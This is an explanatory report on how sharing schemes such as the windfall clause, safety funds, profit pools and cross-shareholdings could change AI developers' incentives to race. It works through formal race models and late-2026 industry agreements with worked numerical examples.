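# How Sharing Compute, Revenue or Safety Spending Changes the Incentives of AI Developers

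## What a sharing scheme is and why AI developers might want one

A sharing scheme is an agreement or rule under which AI developers put compute, revenue or safety spending into a common pool, or share each other's gains or losses. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run their models. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, compete on speed. The first to release a model may win customers and investors, and testing takes time that a rival might not give it. The race might become less dangerous if the winner had to give away part of its gains, or if all the developers jointly paid for safety research. But a badly designed scheme could leave the race unchanged and only lead companies to move revenue off their books.

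Few such schemes exist among AI developers, so most of the evidence about their effects comes from formal models, contracts that AI companies signed for other reasons, laboratory experiments, and pools in other industries. These sources deserve different amounts of trust. A formal model shows only what follows from its assumptions, and a contract shows what two firms agreed to, but not how a pool of rival labs would behave.

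### The five parts of a scheme

Any sharing scheme has a base, the quantity that a developer's payment depends on, such as revenue, profit or training compute, and a rate schedule that turns the base into an amount owed. It also needs a rule for paying out the pool, a rule for who takes part and how they may leave, and some form of enforcement.

Four examples fill in these parts very differently. The windfall clause is a proposal, made in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), that AI firms commit in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large future profits. A joint safety fund has existed since October 2023 and holds a little over $10 million. Its donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). OpenAI and Microsoft have a revenue-share contract,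 on terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. The compute pool in the table is hypothetical.

| | Windfall clause (proposal) | AI Safety Fund (existing) | Compute pool (hypothetical) | OpenAI–Microsoft revenue share (existing contract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yearly profit, as a share of world output | No stated base | Training compute | OpenAI's revenue |
| Rate schedule | 0%, 1%, 20% and 50% in rising brackets | No stated rate | A tenth of each lab's compute | A fixed percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
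| Payout | Broad public benefit, above all repairing harm from AI | Grants for independent safety research | Machine time for safety teams that apply | Microsoft |
| Membership | Any AI firm that signs | Forum founders and philanthropic donors | Labs that sign | The two companies |
| Enforcement | A binding promise; monitoring still to be designed | None stated | Metering; a lab that underpays loses access | Contract law |

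Enforcement is the weakest point. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the windfall clause as voluntary to adopt but binding once adopted. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that firms would escape it through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting, and they doubt that the clause alone could stop a firm that simply defied it. The OpenAI–Microsoft contract is easier to enforce in one respect, because Microsoft receives the money and so has a strong reason to count it. When the beneficiary is humanity at large, someone has to be appointed and paid to do that.

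The rate schedule determines both an average and a marginal rate. The average rate is the total payment divided by the base, and the marginal rate is the share of the next dollar or unit of compute that the developer must contribute. The windfall clause works like an income tax. In its proposers' example, a firm earns $5 trillion in a year when the world's output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output ($268 billion), 1% on the slice from there to $2.68 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, so the average rate is just under 10%, while the marginal rate is 20%. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to gain by earning more, and even in the top bracket a firm keeps half of each extra dollar.

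A cap has the opposite effect. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, citing a person familiar with the matter. Once those payments reach the cap, the marginal rate drops from 20% to zero.

### Three invented labs

Suppose lab A has yearly revenue of $60 billion, lab B has $30 billion and lab C has $10 billion, and each makes 40 cents of profit on every extra dollar of revenue. These are hypothetical round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

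Suppose the three now agree to pay 5% of all revenue above $20 billion into a pool. A owes $2 billion, B owes $500 million and C owes nothing. A's average rate is 3.3% of its revenue and B's is 1.7%, but both face a marginal rate of 5%. On an extra dollar of sales, A and B each keep 35 cents of profit instead of 40, so the levy takes an eighth of the profit on that dollar. A 5% levy on profit would take only 2 cents.

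A lab has to decide whether to join such a scheme and, once it has joined, how much to grow. When A decides whether to join, it weighs the full $2 billion against the benefits it expects from membership, such as a slower race, better safety research or some goodwill from governments. Once A has joined, its decision about how much to grow depends on the 5 cents on the next dollar, not the $2 billion. A scheme can have the intended effect on one decision but not on the other. For example, a flat entry fee of $2 billion would not change a member's incentive to grow, since growing would not raise the fee, but it would cost C a fifth of its yearly revenue, and C would probably stay out.

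Timing can also make the two decisions differ. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what their clause would cost a firm in 2019 that had a 1% chance of reaching windfall profits by 2060, a chance they called very optimistic. After discounting, the expected cost was about $650 million in 2010 dollars, which is modest for a large firm but about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the windfall arrived, the same firm would face the full 20% marginal rate. The expected cost of such a promise is lowest while a windfall seems unlikely, so the clause's proposers wanted firms to sign early.

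### Danger that falls on others

One reason a profitable company might want a sharing scheme is that each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

Suppose A can earn an extra $3 billion by cutting its testing short and releasing a model three months early. Suppose also the shortcut raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the world $500 billion, of which $100 billion would fall on A through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. A's expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It gains $3 billion, so it releases early. Everyone else's expected loss is $4 billion, and A has no commercial reason to count it. Economists call this $4 billion an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who took no part in making it.

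B and C are among those people, and they may be weighing the same shortcut. A's managers may prefer careful testing and still reason that if they wait, B will take the $3 billion and the danger will be about the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) starts from this pressure, noting that in formal models of the competition, firms face strong incentives to deploy systems before they are safe. The heads of the real labs talk in similar terms. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, September 2026) reported OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs" and that slower progress would be worth them. The article also named competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. These statements come from interested parties and carry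 less weight than a change in what the companies do.

The textbook remedy would charge A the $4 billion. But nobody can measure that one percentage point, so a sharing scheme has to be based on something accountants can measure. It might take part of the gain from being first. If A had to give away more than two-thirds of the extra $3 billion, it would keep less than the $1 billion it expects to lose, so it would wait. Much of the trouble with sharing schemes arises because a levy on revenue or profit takes as much from a dollar earned by careful work as from one earned by haste.

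O'Keefe and colleagues gave four motives for the windfall clause: helping workers who lose their jobs to automation, limiting inequality, keeping society stable and strengthening the norm that AI should serve everyone. Slowing the race was not its main purpose, but Bova and colleagues considered the clause as a way to discourage premature deployment, in a model of how sharing the prize changes the race.

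### Safety research that rivals can use

The other problem is that developers may invest too little in safety research. If A publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, B and C can use it too, without taking anything away from A. This makes the published method a public good, which is something that many can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because those who pay for them cannot collect from the others who benefit.

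Suppose that each dollar of published safety research is worth $1.50 to the three labs together, split in proportion to their revenue: 90 cents to A, 45 cents to B and 15 cents to C. Together they would gain by spending the dollar, but no lab gains by spending it alone, since even A would pay a dollar to receive 90 cents. If all three spend nothing, none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it leaves all three labs worse off than they need to be.

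A common fund can improve on it. Suppose the labs raise $1 billion, again in proportion to revenue. Every lab then gains, because A pays $600 million for research worth $900 million to it, B pays $300 million for research worth $450 million to it, and C pays $100 million for research worth $150 million to it.

But each developer would gain more by leaving if the others stayed. If C leaves, the fund still raises $900 million, and C gets $135 million of benefit from the research without paying, compared with a net gain of $50 million if it stays. Benefiting from what others pay in while paying little or nothing is called free-riding. A would also gain more outside the fund, where it would get $360 million of benefit from what B and C paid for, compared with a gain of $300 million inside. Whether A leaves depends on whether it expects the fund to survive without it. If B and C would give up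 the fund once A left, A would gain nothing by leaving, so it stays.

Real safety research is a less pure case than this. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) counts the company's work on AI safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) among activities that have both a public benefit and a for-profit value, and gives that as the reason for keeping them in the company. Customers may well pay more for a model that does not misbehave. So labs will do some safety research on their own, and the shortage should be worst where the results help every developer but don't help any of them sell a product.

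A common fund of this kind also doesn't change the incentive to release early. Lab A still gains $3 billion by shipping three months early, however much it has paid for research, unless that research makes careful testing quicker. Similarly, a scheme that shares the winner's profits may slow the labs down without producing any safety results.

### What exists in late 2026

The most prominent agreement among American developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Its premise, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’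 AI development*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of sharing.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into outside systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*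 lists deadlines the companies accepted at a later meeting with officials. They are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each board committee should have met.

None of this creates a pool, a penalty or a limit on speed. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the arrangement was "no substitute for hard law". Of the five parts, the Accord has members and the beginnings of an audit system, but it lacks a base, a rate and anything to pay out. An auditor who can verify a lab's controls might one day also verify its safety spending, and any pool based on that spending would need such verification.

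Other recent agreements also deal with testing and standards. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies are also planning their own safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

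Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is closer to a windfall clause. Subject to stockholder approval, the company will commit 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The share given away can therefore grow with the company's success, much as it does under the windfall brackets. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, its board decides whether to make the increases, and no rival takes part. OpenAI has proposed a broader "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, whose returns could go directly to the public. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that the companies had yet to settle how such plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

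A search of the news in late 2026 found no agreement among frontier developers to pool compute or revenue, though a private one could exist. Several developers do pool money in the AI Safety Fund, but its $10 million is only one ten-thousandth of what the three invented labs take in each year.

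## How sharing the winner's profits changes the race

If the winner of the race had to share its profits, developers would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to hurry. The evidence for this comes mainly from formal models in which developers choose how careful to be or how fast to go.

### A race that rewards skipping precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker engineering by skipping precautions. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

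A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how bad losing is relative to disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the winner can be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff is about s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e, or up to the maximum of 1 if that is lower, without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake it.

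If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.3 it gets by losing.

The average chance of disaster across many possible races grows with enmity and usually with the number of teams. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give a 23% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 42% if enmity is 1, and to 45% if enmity stays at 0.5 but there are five teams.

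They also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. In the same two-team race, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 19% if each team knows only its own, and 23% if all capabilities are public. This is a problem for sharing schemes, because a pool that meters its members' compute would show each member how far ahead or behind it is.

### What a pledged share does to the winner's caution

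A sharing scheme works by lowering e. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to this race, under which the winner gives away a pledged share τ of the prize. Their parameter e_wc measures how bad a firm finds the donation relative to disaster. At e_wc = 0, a firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at e_wc = 1, it places no value on donated money.

Under the clause, a safe win is worth 1 − τ·e_wc to the winner, because it keeps 1 − τ and values the donated share at less than its full amount. The donation is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so it cancels out of the difference between their payoffs, which shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. The runner-up's behavior depends on this difference relative to the value of winning, so the clause in effect multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc), and the winner's safety rises accordingly.

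The table continues the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and supposes that e_wc is 0.4.

| Pledged share τ | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

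Pledging half the prize raises the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.64, and pledging about 71% makes the race fully safe. The 71% pledge also raises the winner's payoff from 0.4 to about 0.71 (the match with the pledged share is a coincidence of these inputs). The winner gives away most of the prize but is certain to collect the rest, whereas without the pledge it faced a 60% chance of getting nothing. Pledging more than 71% adds no safety and only costs the winner money.

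The closer the race, the larger the pledge needed for full safety. With a lead of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the pledged share must be about 94%. If the pledge is made before anyone knows how large the lead will be, only pledging the whole prize guarantees full safety. The windfall clause as drafted is much weaker, since the winner in its proposers' $5 trillion example gives away just under 10% of its profit. In the table, a pledge of that size raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43.

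The result also depends on how much the firms value the donations. If they value donated money as highly as their own, pledging half the prize raises safety to 0.8. If they regard it as worthless, the clause has no effect on safety at any pledged share, because it reduces the value of winning and the gap by the same proportion. Firms that stand to gain might still not sign.

### A race measured in months

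Teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs instead choose how much of their compute to use for making models more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all the labs.

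Going slower reduces the danger in this model because safety knowledge builds up, so each month of safety research makes every later, more capable system less dangerous. The delay also adds risk, since the world spends longer with systems that are already dangerous, but with Gan's numbers the reduction in danger is larger.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant and not enmity, so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75%. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month cuts cumulative hazard by at least

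Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects that a lab prefers profits sooner. The fraction π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own at the end, and κ is how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

In the baseline there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, π is one half and κ is 0.075. With these values, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55%, compared with a third if all are level. The hurdle has three components:

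- Discounting contributes 0.25% a month. Three labs acting as one would face only this.
- The part of the hazard that falls on the other labs, which each lab ignores, adds another 0.50%.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%, because a month's delay hands some of the lab's chances to its rivals.

Together they come to 8.3% a month, after rounding. The labs therefore put 50% of their compute into capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three labs to maximise their joint value, each would put 0.06% of its compute into capability research. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would be 6%.

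Most of the contest term is a loss to the labs as a group, because a lab that gains a month on its rivals takes winning chances from them without making the prize larger. Gan also finds that the hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% a month for two to 10.6% for four.

### Pooling the prize in Gan's model

Gan does not model a profit pool. The result that follows is an inference from the paper's equations, not one of its findings.

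If the winner pays a fraction τ of the prize into a pool that the labs split equally, each lab receives the same amount from the pool whoever wins, and the labs compete only for the remaining 1 − τ of the prize. This is Gan's original game with a smaller prize and a larger guaranteed stake for each lab. The total value at stake doesn't change, so the prize's share of it falls from π to (1 − τ)π. Pooling therefore multiplies the contest term by 1 − τ and leaves the other terms unchanged.

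The research shares and risks in this table come from several cases that Gan worked out for other purposes, in which the hurdle has the same value as under a pool.

| Fraction of the prize pooled | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.19 | 6.8 | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
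| 0.73 | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Pooling half the prize matches Gan's case with a halved prize share, and pooling all of it matches the case with no contest. Pooling the second half removes more risk than pooling the first, about 37 percentage points compared with 26. In the example based on Bova and colleagues' model, by contrast, raising the pledge above 71% did not improve safety further. Even when the whole prize is pooled, the labs go faster than they would under a common rule, because each still ignores the hazard it creates for the others.

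Who receives the money also matters. If the winner gives half the prize to outsiders and the labs put no value on the gift, the hurdle in Gan's equations falls only to about 5.75% a month, compared with 4.5% if the labs split the money among themselves. A lab has more to lose in a catastrophe if it expects a payment from the pool than if it expects the money to go elsewhere. A pool among rivals therefore slows the race more than a donation of the same size, but it does nothing for the people the windfall clause is meant to help.

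A pool that leaves out an important lab would probably reduce the risk much less. Gan examines a simpler case, in which one of the three labs cuts its research share to the coordinated level of 0.06% and the other two respond as they like. They cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

### How far to trust the numbers

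All of Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the prize share. Gan also started from labs that spend half their compute on research, found that discounting and ignored hazard could explain only 0.75% of an 8.3% hurdle, and set κ, the contest's strength, so that the contest explained the rest. The model therefore shows how large the prize's effect would have to be if real labs behaved like the modeled ones, but it cannot confirm that the prize drives real labs.

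The conclusion is weaker when the danger is lower. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month and a common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8%. Pooling the whole prize would remove the contest and cut the risk to about 10%. This would close 69% of the gap between 25% and 3.8%, compared with 91% in the baseline.

At lower levels of danger the prize matters less, and below about 11.8% it no longer matters. Labs would then devote at least half their compute to research even with no prize, because they discount the future and ignore the danger to others. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not assume a takeoff at full speed, so the model should probably use a higher figure, but someone who uses the survey figures unadjusted has little reason to expect much from a prize pool.

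The result also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Ignoring two-thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. If strict liability, for example, had already made each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, the labs would spend 3.1% of their compute on research, with a risk of 33%, while still competing for the prize. Removing the contest at that point accounts for only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the baseline and 44% in the lower-hazard case. The 91% figure applies to a profit pool introduced on its own, and the 39% figure applies to one introduced after an effective liability law.

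Some of the research shares are also hard to take literally. A lab that put one three-hundredth of its compute into research would hardly remain a frontier developer. The labs in the model can go this low because Gan leaves income from customers out of their goals and fixes their research share for the whole period. Gan's model is better evidence about the direction of profit sharing's effect than about its size. The model of Bova and colleagues agrees on the direction, although the two describe the danger quite differently.

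### Sharing findings instead of profits

Labs could also share the lead itself. Gan considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, and every lab's research would advance the same frontier. A lab that sped up would bring forward the benefits and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so it would weigh the whole danger against its own impatience, as the group would. The labs would slow to the coordinated pace, using an average of 0.06% of compute for research, and the risk would be 6%, whereas pooling the entire prize still leaves a 12% risk.

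This formal result describes an ideal case, and real releases fall short of it. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds back its best work has a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also read the findings. A profit pool is less demanding because labs can share money without revealing how they earned it.

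### Sharing also discourages useful work

Neither model includes any good work that sharing the prize might discourage, so neither could have shown harm from discouraging it. Armstrong's teams cannot improve their capability, and Gan's labs lose nothing they value except time and chances of winning when they do less research.

The standard result on this drawback comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The paper considers a group whose members share what they produce but cannot observe each other's effort. A member works as hard as the group would want only if it receives the full value of the last bit of output it adds. But the members cannot all receive the whole of an extra dollar, because there is only one dollar to divide. So if the group always pays out exactly what it earns, a condition called budget balance, at least one member will do too little.

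Suppose Lab A can spend $1 billion on a medical model that would bring in $2 billion, all from new customers. If three labs split all such income equally, A would receive $667 million, less than the project's cost, so it would drop the project. If they pooled only half, A would keep two-thirds of the income, or $1.33 billion, and go ahead. It would still turn down any project that brought in less than $1.50 per dollar spent.

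Letting A deduct its costs before it pays into the pool would help, because a project that is profitable overall would then still be profitable for A. But A cannot deduct a manager's attention or an engineer's late nights. Holmström's analysis concerns this kind of effort, and much of what produces a better model depends on it. Pooling profits therefore weakens A's incentive to make this effort as well as its incentive to rush.

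Sports leagues, which have shared revenue for decades, show the same effect. In a simple model, two equal clubs compete for $100 million of revenue, and each club's share depends on how much of the playing talent it buys. Without sharing, a club that takes an extra $1 million from its opponent keeps all of it. If each club must give the other 20% of its revenue, the club keeps $800,000 of that million but loses the $200,000 its opponent would have paid it out of the same money, so it gains $600,000 overall. Both clubs then spend 40% less on talent.

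Stefan Szymanski and Stefan Késenne reached a similar conclusion in *Competitive Balance and Gate Revenue Sharing in Team Sports* (2004), a theoretical paper in which sharing revenue lowers total investment in players. Data from American baseball provide some support. In *Leveling the Playing Field or Just Lowering Salaries?* (2007), John Solow and Anthony Krautmann found that revenue sharing reduced players' pay but did little to make the teams more equal.

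Clubs spend largely to compete for a fixed number of wins, and a pool that dampened a similar contest between AI labs would be working as intended. But a league that spends less on players still plays its full season, whereas if labs spend less on research, some useful products arrive later or not at all. The case for a pool therefore depends on how much of the labs' spending is a fight over position. In Gan's baseline, that fight accounts for more than nine-tenths of the hurdle, but this result follows from how Gan fitted the model.

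### Who controls the donated money

Some critics of the windfall clause argue that it could make the race worse, because the executives who run the labs may care more about deciding how a fortune is spent than about owning it.

A chief executive who owns 10% of a company receives a tenth of any windfall if there is no clause. Under a clause that takes half, she receives only 5%, but if she also decides where the donations go, she controls another 50%. She then prefers the clause as long as directing a dollar of donations is worth more to her than 10 cents of her own money. Many wealthy people have political or philanthropic projects they value far more than that. A rival executive would see trillions of dollars go to causes he may oppose, and his own shares in the wider economy would benefit less from the winner's success.

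The race model can represent this objection if the winner and the losers value the donations differently. In the earlier example, half the prize is pledged. Here, the winner also values the donations it directs as highly as its own profits. If the runner-up dislikes those donations exactly as much as it dislikes the winner's profits, the clause changes nothing and safety remains at 0.4. If the runner-up finds them 80% as bad as a disaster, safety falls to about 0.31. Bova and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that every firm places the same value on the donations.

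Supporters can answer that the proposal does not give executives this power. In O'Keefe and colleagues' design, the firm contracts with and pays a separate "distributor", and protection from improper influence is among the distributor's design requirements. The critics expect executives to have a large say in setting up any such body. They also doubt that a board would restrain executives much, since many founders hold extra votes or choose friendly directors. Anthropic will itself own its planned Public Benefit Fund, which gives the critics' concern some support.

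Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would take that power away from executives, but for shareholders who already give a lot to charity, it would be almost the same as having no clause. A more promising answer is to name the same beneficiaries for every signatory in advance. The donated money then goes to the same places whoever wins, so no developer has to race to stop a rival from directing it. The developers would have to agree on the list before any of them knew who was ahead.

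### Shares in rivals

A lab that owns part of a rival loses money on its stake when it takes business from that rival. The stake is therefore a partial form of prize sharing, and it requires no pool or new institution.

Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of the effect, though this too is an inference and not a result in the paper. Suppose three labs swap shares so that each keeps 80% of its own value and owns 10% of each of the others. If a lab then wins a dollar of the prize from its rivals, it keeps 80 cents and loses 10 cents on its shares in them, for a net gain of 70 cents. The hurdle therefore falls from 8.3% to about 5.9% a month. Gan's nearest cases suggest that the labs would spend between 11% and 25% of their compute on research, and that the risk would be between 53% and 66%. Because the shares cover a rival's whole value and not only the prize, each lab would also take some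 account of the hazard it creates for the others. But owning shares in rivals also weakens a lab's incentive to undercut them on price, so customers might pay for part of the safety through higher prices.

The largest real holdings of this kind are in Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives Amazon's stake as 14.7% and Google's as 13.7%. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them into shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the combined value of the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Both companies develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

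These stakes have a much weaker effect than the swap among three labs. Suppose Google gains a dollar of the prize, half from Anthropic and half from OpenAI. Through its shares in Anthropic, Google loses 13.7% of the 50 cents that came from Anthropic, or about 7 cents. It loses nothing on the 50 cents from OpenAI. For Google alone, that is roughly like pledging 7% of the prize. The stakes are also small compared with the owners' other business. They equal about 5% of Amazon's market value and 4% of Alphabet's at the prices expected before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

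The stakes also give Anthropic no reason to slow down. The shares carry no votes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at the company. A shareholder in this position can hold back its own AI work to protect its investment, but it cannot make Anthropic do the same. Anthropic would need shares in Google, or a claim on Google's profits, to have a similar reason to hold back.

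Buying the shares may even speed up the race. Alongside the listing, seven suppliers of chips and cloud services, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock from Anthropic, which can spend the money on more computing power. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers and direct rivals. They also collect a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms, so they profit from its sales as well as its share price.

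## Revenue shares between model makers and the firms they work with

The fee that Amazon and Google collect when they sell Anthropic's models is a revenue share between firms at different stages of production. In a typical arrangement, one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it into a product, such as an assistant for doctors. The builder receives a fraction δ of the product's revenue. Firms sign such contracts far more readily than they join pools with rivals. The contracts raise a similar problem, because a firm will do less safety work if it keeps only part of the return.

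### Why both firms do too little

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari built a formal model of this arrangement in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). It has a general developer and a specialist, who act in this order:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, if there are any.
2. The two firms bargain over δ.
3. The general developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
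4. The specialist raises the safety level to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns rβ₁. The general developer receives δ of this and the specialist receives the rest.

In this economic model, either firm can walk away from the deal, and then both earn nothing. Revenue rises with safety, so the model covers only safety that customers pay for. Neither firm would have a reason to reduce a danger that fell entirely on outsiders.

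The specialist moves last and adds safety until one more unit would cost it more than its share, 1 − δ, of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. The general developer makes the same calculation with its own share, δ, and contributes δr/2c₀.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5 and each firm earns about 0.188. A single company that owned both stages would contribute 0.5 at each, raising safety to 1 and total profit from 0.375 to 0.5. Separate firms contribute less because an extra unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, but the firm that pays for it receives only half. Holmström found the same reduction in effort in teams.

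Changing the split doesn't solve this. With equal costs, safety stays at 0.5 for every split δ, because one firm cuts back by as much as the other adds. With unequal costs, joint profit is highest when the firm that can improve safety more cheaply gets the larger share. If the specialist's costs are twice the general developer's, that share is two-thirds of the revenue, which goes to the general developer. Even then, safety reaches only about 0.42, compared with 0.75 under a single owner.

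### How a weak safety floor backfires

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4 and makes the specialist responsible for meeting it. The firms already reach 0.5 without any rule, so this minimum seems harmless.

But the general developer now knows that the specialist must bring the product's safety level up to 0.4 in any case. If the general developer contributes nothing, it still collects half the revenue, which is worth 0.20 to it, more than the 0.188 it earned before. The specialist has to do all the safety work and earns only 0.04, but it stays because it would earn nothing by leaving. The product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

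The table applies the model's formulas to an equal split that the firms cannot renegotiate. The last row is Laufer and colleagues' own worked example.

| Minimum safety level | General developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
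| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal revenue split, any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. If the floor is lower, the general developer earns more by contributing as before. A floor above 0.5 raises safety because it exceeds what the firms would have done anyway, but if it is higher than 2, the two firms cannot both cover their costs and there is no product.

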